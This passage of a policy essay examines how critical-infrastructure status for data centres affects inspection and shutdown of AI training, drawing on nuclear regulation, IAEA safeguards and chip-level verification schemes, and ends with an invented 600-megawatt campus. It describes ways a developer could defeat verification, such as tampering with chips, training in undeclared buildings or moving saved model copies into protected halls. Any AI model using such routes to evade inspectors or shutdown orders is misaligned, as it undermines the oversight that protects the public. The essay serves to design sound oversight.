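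This obstacle is only a prediction. Critical status does not by itself require visitors to hold clearance, and most commercial data halls admit customers and engineers without it. A regulator can also clear a team in advance. Clearance would become an obstacle if the government declared a site a prohibited place or if the developer worked on classified contracts. Some classified work is outside the Bill's inspection system because of the exemptions for the intelligence agencies and for services that handle secret government material. The AI Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. If a state trains a dangerous model for itself, ordinary inspectors may have no right to see it, even with clearance.

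Data centres also have their own visitor rules, such as booking ahead and staying with an escort. These rules cannot override a statutory right of entry, but even a short delay matters more for an AI inspection than for a security one. A developer can stop a training run in seconds and move the saved copy elsewhere, whereas a security inspection covers things like the cooling system, which an operator can't rebuild in an hour.

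### Objections to foreign inspectors

Critical status seems most likely to cause trouble for international inspections. If governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check the others' data centres, but officials would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into buildings they had declared vital to national security.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request inspections of one another's facilities at short notice. When Congress passed the law to carry out the treaty in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security interests. Congress could add the same exception to an AI treaty, and the president could easily cite a site's critical status to justify using it.

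Export controls could cause a similar problem. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so a foreign inspector might need a licence to look closely at the equipment. Whether a licence is needed depends on the technology and the inspector's nationality, and the rule would apply whether or not the data centre was designated as critical infrastructure.

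Britain is adding its own restriction. Telecompaper reports that the government committed in October to limiting international information-sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). In August, Lord Alton and others had proposed instead to stop regulators from sharing information where doing so could lead to an unfair trial. The government's version is simpler, and there are good reasons not to tell a hostile state about the weak points of a British data centre, but it excludes China, Japan and South Korea. An international agreement that included China would need a separate legal route for sharing inspection findings.

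There is no reported case of critical status stopping a safety inspection of an AI data centre, whether by foreign inspectors or any others. This is weak reassurance, because hardly anyone has yet tried to inspect one. Governments would object to inspectors from rival states entering a building that runs military software even if it had never been designated critical.

### Checking a training run without seeing its secrets

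Researchers have been working on ways to verify AI training while revealing little else, which would weaken the security objection. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early scheme. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and check that they matched the record. They would also repeat short stretches of the training to make sure the record was genuine. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so the model would never leave the developer's control.

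The sample can be small. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a hidden training run and inspectors picked *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a site where 3,000 of 30,000 chips were secretly training a forbidden model, checking 44 would give inspectors a 99 per cent chance of catching it. If only 300 chips were involved, they would need to check about 460 for the same chance. These chips often sit eight to a server, so even if each of the 44 were in a different server, the inspection would interrupt about 1 per cent of the site. That little disruption should satisfy a rule like the one in regulation 16 about keeping services running.

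The calculation assumes that the chips' records are accurate and that inspectors know about every chip. A developer could defeat it by tampering with the chips or by training in an undeclared building. Inspectors would therefore need to go inside to count the chips, check their serial numbers and examine some of them for tampering.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A device on the network cables could show whether thousands of chips were exchanging data in the pattern typical of training, and sensors could compare that with the power the chips drew. If one layer failed, or one country had secretly compromised it, the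 others might still catch a violation.

These methods need different amounts of physical access. Inspectors would have to install the monitoring devices and come back to check the seals. Chips with trustworthy built-in recording could report remotely most of the time, but someone would still have to confirm that they were where their owner said. Interviews with staff need no access to the machines, but they depend on the government not punishing people for talking. At a mixed site, a device on a shared cable might also pick up hospital traffic, so AI chips would be much easier to monitor if they had their own hall and network.

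Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies have not been built or properly tested. Narayan told MPs that managing AI risk may increasingly depend on independent verification of developers' claims, and that the government would "explore" how British expertise in hardware could help, but gave no budget or deadline. If governments reached an agreement before the devices were ready, they would have to rely on on-site inspectors to count chips and to check that the power was off at sites where a halt had been promised.

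## How a law can protect a site and keep it open to inspection and shutdown

Nuclear power is a good example of how a state can guard a site closely and still control what happens inside it. The United States counts nuclear reactors among its sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at every plant, and can order any plant to shut down.

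### Guards at the gate and inspectors inside

The Code of Federal Regulations requires American nuclear power plants to each have at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, anyone who knowingly damages a reactor faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. The same penalties apply to anyone who interrupts normal operation by tampering with the controls, even if they break nothing. A trespass provision in the U.S. Code allows up to a year in prison for wilfully breaking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's entry and weapons rules at a fenced site. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires operators to keep their physical security plans from the public.

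The regulator still has access to protected nuclear plants. The *Inspections* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to give NRC staff a rent-free office where nobody can overhear them. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access" on the same terms as employees, once they have passed the identity, security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. According to the NRC, the programme began in 1978, and its inspectors read logbooks, watch tests and hear safety complaints from workers. Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, to keep them from growing too close to the people they oversee.

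The law therefore treats the public and inspectors differently, and a data-centre law could do the same. But a right of entry achieves little if inspectors seldom use it. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 per cent, though each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will take over running mock attacks on their own plants by 2028, while the NRC observes. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators questioned whether the agency had assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety, security and independent oversight.

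### The five reactors ordered shut in March 1979

On 8 March 1979 the operator of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania explained to NRC staff why two computer programs gave different figures for the stress an earthquake would put on its pipes. The older program, used by the engineering firm Stone & Webster, added the loads from simultaneous sideways and up-and-down shaking with their plus and minus signs, so they could cancel out. Loads of +10 and −8, for example, would total 2. An accepted method, which takes the square root of the sum of the squares, gives about 13. The NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) called the older program's technique "potentially unconservative", meaning that it could make pipes look stronger than they were.

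Stone & Webster had also used the program for four other reactors. *Prompt Notifications for All Meetings to Be Held* (Stello, 1979) lists all five: Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The NRC ordered them shut down on 13 March, five days after the meeting and two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (Fort Myers News-Press, 1979) put their combined capacity at about 4,107 megawatts. Beaver Valley 1 had already stopped on 9 March and Surry 2 was down for repairs, so the orders stopped at most three running reactors.

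Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, issued the Surry orders under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and NRC regulations, finding that public health and safety required immediate action. The Surry 1 reactor had to reach cold shutdown within 48 hours and stay there until the NRC ordered otherwise. The company had 20 days to answer under oath, and it or any other interested person could request a hearing, but the company had to shut the reactor down first.

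Nobody had shown that the pipes would fail. Kenneke (1979) told the commissioners in a memo, *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, that a typical site in the eastern United States could expect an earthquake as large as the one used for the plants' operating standard only once every 200 to 400 years. Neither the operators nor NRC staff had weighed the risk of running the reactors for a few more months against the cost of stopping them. By the memo's figures, replacement power for the four reactors that had recently been running cost about $1.4 million a day. Witnesses for Stone & Webster proposed running the plants at lower power, watching for earthquakes and adding staff instead of shutting down. The NRC's chairman replied in a letter to Congress that the agency could not be sure the plants would shut down safely in an earthquake (NRC, 1979).

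The NRC's lawyers conceded that the law was unclear, but concluded that the agency had no authority to weigh broad economic effects such as extra oil imports. They thought the agency could let the reactors run during peak demand only if doing so created no undue risk. Congress had thus given safety priority over keeping an essential service running.

That priority was feasible because other power stations could make up for the lost power. By Kenneke's figures, New England expected to have about 2,900 megawatts to spare that summer without Maine Yankee. But the orders also made operators prefer redoing their calculations to strengthening the pipes, apparently because they feared that changing the hardware would require a hearing before they could restart. A law on AI shutdowns should avoid giving companies a reason to postpone repairs.

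The modern critical-infrastructure system did not exist in 1979, so these orders alone do not show what happens to a designated site. But reactors have since gained critical-infrastructure status, and the NRC can still order them to shut down. Britain's standard nuclear site licence similarly requires the operator to shut down any plant or process if the Office for Nuclear Regulation directs it to, and to get the regulator's consent before restarting.

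### Managed access under international safeguards

Foreign inspectors are a harder case, because the state itself may want to hide something from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly use nuclear material for weapons. After Iraq was found to have hidden a weapons programme from routine inspections, governments negotiated a model "additional protocol" giving inspectors access to more places. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) covers the main arguments in the 1996–97 talks.

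IAEA inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The state may ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits, to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. The limits must still allow the IAEA to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If inspectors cannot see a room, the state has to help them check for these another way.

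The Chemical Weapons Convention lists methods for protecting secrets during inspections, such as covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose rooms at random. At an AI data centre, the developer could turn off its screens while inspectors counted the chips and read the power meters, so that they would learn how much computing was going on without seeing the model.

The weakness of managed access is that each side can accuse the other of bad faith. In 2015 Iranian technicians took the samples themselves at the Parchin military site while the IAEA monitored them. The IAEA said it could vouch for the samples, but critics said that Iran should not collect evidence in an investigation of its own conduct. An AI agreement would therefore need to settle in advance who may touch the machines.

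### Where the comparison fails

An American company needs a licence to run a power reactor, which helped the NRC greatly in 1979. To shut the plants down, the NRC only had to show that it could no longer be confident they met an earthquake standard their operators had already accepted. It did not have to prove that a disaster was coming. Companies in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia can train an AI model without a licence. A minister who wanted to stop a training run would have to show what was dangerous about it, with no agreed standard for a safe model.

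The licence also lets the government keep an essential service running. Under the U.S. Code, if the NRC revokes a plant's licence but the public still needs its electricity, the agency can take over the plant and have it operated, paying just compensation. No comparable arrangement exists for a data centre that hosts hospital records, though Parliament or Congress could create one.

Data centres also differ physically from reactors. The grid can replace one reactor's electricity with another's, but a hospital cannot get its records from a different data centre unless someone has already copied them there. A closed reactor stays closed, but a developer can resume training a model elsewhere from a saved copy, so an AI shutdown order would have to cover the copies as well as the building.

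Governments could require licences for the largest training runs, but some powers to stop an activity don't depend on licensing. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a British inspector can prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, with immediate effect if necessary. Nobody appears to have tried this on AI training, and an inspector would struggle to connect a particular run to a particular injury. Parliament could create a similar power for AI without first licensing the whole industry, provided it could specify what risk would justify using it.

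### The clauses that decide how a designation works

Parliament or Congress would have to decide whether to designate services or whole buildings. The main security duty in Britain's NIS Regulations 2018 covers the computer systems on which an essential service relies, whereas the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 licenses a site. Designating a whole building gives a chatbot the same status as patient records, as a Potters Bar interviewee complained. Designating only services avoids this, but a landlord may not know which machines to leave out. It still seems better, because the law could require any operator that wants the status to keep a list of the machines involved, and it is useful anyway to find out what a hospital depends on.

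A list does not help much if one switch controls everything. Banking had a similar problem in the 2008 financial crisis, when losses in investment banking threatened the accounts that people use to pay their bills. Parliament responded with the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which made the largest banks put everyday deposits and payments in a separate company. The heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the Chancellor in 2025 to scrap the rule, arguing that it held back lending and was now redundant. Data-centre operators could fairly object too, since separation would mean buying duplicate equipment and losing some freedom to move chips between training and customer work. Requiring separation would be much cheaper for new buildings than for old ones.

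An express safety override would state that critical status and continuity duties are no defence to a shutdown order. UK telecoms law comes close to this. Although communications is a critical sector, the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a telecoms provider's service to protect public safety, public health or national security. American nuclear rules also contain an override, which lets the company running a plant suspend a security measure in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative is apparent. A licensed operator must approve the decision, and the company must report it and restore the measure as soon as it can.

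An AI law could copy a clause from Britain's 2018 protocol with the IAEA, under which the protocol overrides the main safeguards agreement if the two conflict (UK government, 2018). Critics of shutdown powers worry that a government could use vague safety grounds for political leverage. An override clause in an AI law should therefore apply only to orders that meet a defined test, and should not itself create a new power.

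An exception for lawful protest would limit the heavier offences that critical status can trigger. In 2024 Canada made it a crime to interfere with essential infrastructure with intent to cause certain harms, such as a serious risk to public health or safety. People taking part in advocacy, protest or dissent do not commit this offence unless they intend one of those harms. Prosecutors may find intent hard to prove against an actual saboteur. Civil-liberties critics worry that police can arrest people at the gate and leave the question of intent for the trial. An exception would protect peaceful protesters better if it also stated that briefly blocking an entrance is not enough to show intent.

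The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive is a partial model for publishing power and water data. It requires member states to make data centres publish information that includes their energy and water use, but it exempts confidential business information, and the public still sees only aggregated figures. Operators say that detailed figures could reveal their capacity to competitors. The US Clean Air Act denies trade-secret protection to emissions data. A data-centre law could do the same for each site's annual electricity and water use while keeping wiring diagrams and pipe routes secret.

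A law can include a review clause or an expiry clause. A review clause requires ministers to report on whether the law is working, but the law continues even if the report is poor or late. An expiry clause ends the law unless legislators renew it. Congress's 2014 Act on security at chemical plants had an expiry clause, so inspectors lost their right of entry in 2023 although the chemicals were as dangerous as before. A data-centre law could use both. The designation might expire after five years unless ministers showed that it was still needed, while inspection and shutdown powers would continue with regular reviews. Operators would then lose their privileges in a political deadlock, but the powers that protect the public would remain.

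The rules for challenging an order determine who bears the risk of a mistake until the challenge is decided. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, a reactor operator can ask an NRC hearing officer to lift an order's immediate effect on the ground that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to respond and must persuade the officer that the evidence is adequate. The officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime, and a ruling in the operator's favour has no effect until the Commission acts on it. British health and safety law is more favourable to businesses, because a company can appeal to an employment tribunal, which can suspend a prohibition notice before the full hearing.

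The American rule can keep a safe plant closed for weeks, while the British rule could let a dangerous activity restart. Stone & Webster's defenders essentially complained about the first problem in 1979. For AI, a dangerous restart is worse, because a developer that won a few days' suspension of the shutdown order could finish the training run or copy the model. A sensible compromise would forbid any suspension for the first two weeks but guarantee a full hearing on the evidence within that time.

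### An invented 600-megawatt campus

In this invented example, a campus uses 600 megawatts. Of that, 60 megawatts power halls that run patient records for hospitals and process card payments, and 540 megawatts power halls that train AI models. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the training halls hold 270,000 to 360,000 chips. One substation, one cooling plant and one central network serve the whole campus. The government has the legal power to order a shutdown and has good evidence that a training run is dangerous.

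If the law designates the whole campus and does not mention wiring, officials who do not trust the operator would have to cut the main supply and stop the generators, which would also take down the hospitals and the payment system. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the operator's staff to stop the training servers group by group. Designation could also make the campus harder to switch off in future. If the continuity duty covered all 600 megawatts, the operator might install 200 backup generators of 3 megawatts each, while the service halls alone would need 20.

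If the law designates only the service halls, the operator has no continuity duty for the training halls and cannot claim in court that those halls have critical status. This improves the government's legal position, but the two sets of halls still share a main power supply. Cutting it would interrupt access to patient records, and the hospitals would have as strong a legal case against that as before.

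Suppose the law also requires separate power and network controls. Officials can then carry out the order by disconnecting the training halls, which stops 90 per cent of the campus's computing without interrupting the hospitals, the payment system or any other essential service.

| What the law does | What a shutdown order interrupts | The operator's best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Designates the whole campus | All 600 MW if officials cut the main supply | Patients and shoppers would suffer, and the whole site is officially critical |
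| Designates only the service halls | Still all 600 MW if officials cut the main supply | Patients and shoppers would suffer |
| Designates only the service halls and requires separate controls | The 540 MW of training | The company would lose money |

The operator's losses could still be large. If each of 270,000 chips earned $2 an hour, stopping them would cost about $13 million a day. But a minister can weigh lost revenue against a danger to the public much more easily than they can weigh a risk to hospital patients against it.

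To make the separation work in practice, the law should also require each side to have its own cooling supply. If the cooling plant took its power from the training side, the service halls would begin to overheat soon after a shutdown order, much as the NHS data centres did in the 2022 heatwave. Drills like those in Sobel's clause could reveal such a dependence before an emergency.

Officials should also avoid disconnecting 540 megawatts all at once if they can spare a few minutes. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid almost instantly after a fault on a power line, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. Staff could stop the training first, then open the breakers in stages while inspectors watched the meters.

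Finally, if the service halls that stay on contained AI chips, the developer could move its saved copy there and continue training under the protection meant for hospitals. By Barnett's figures, 60 megawatts of such chips could train some leading models. The order would have to forbid the transfer and block the network link between the two sides. Inspectors would need access to the service halls to check that they were still doing only the work for which the law protected them.
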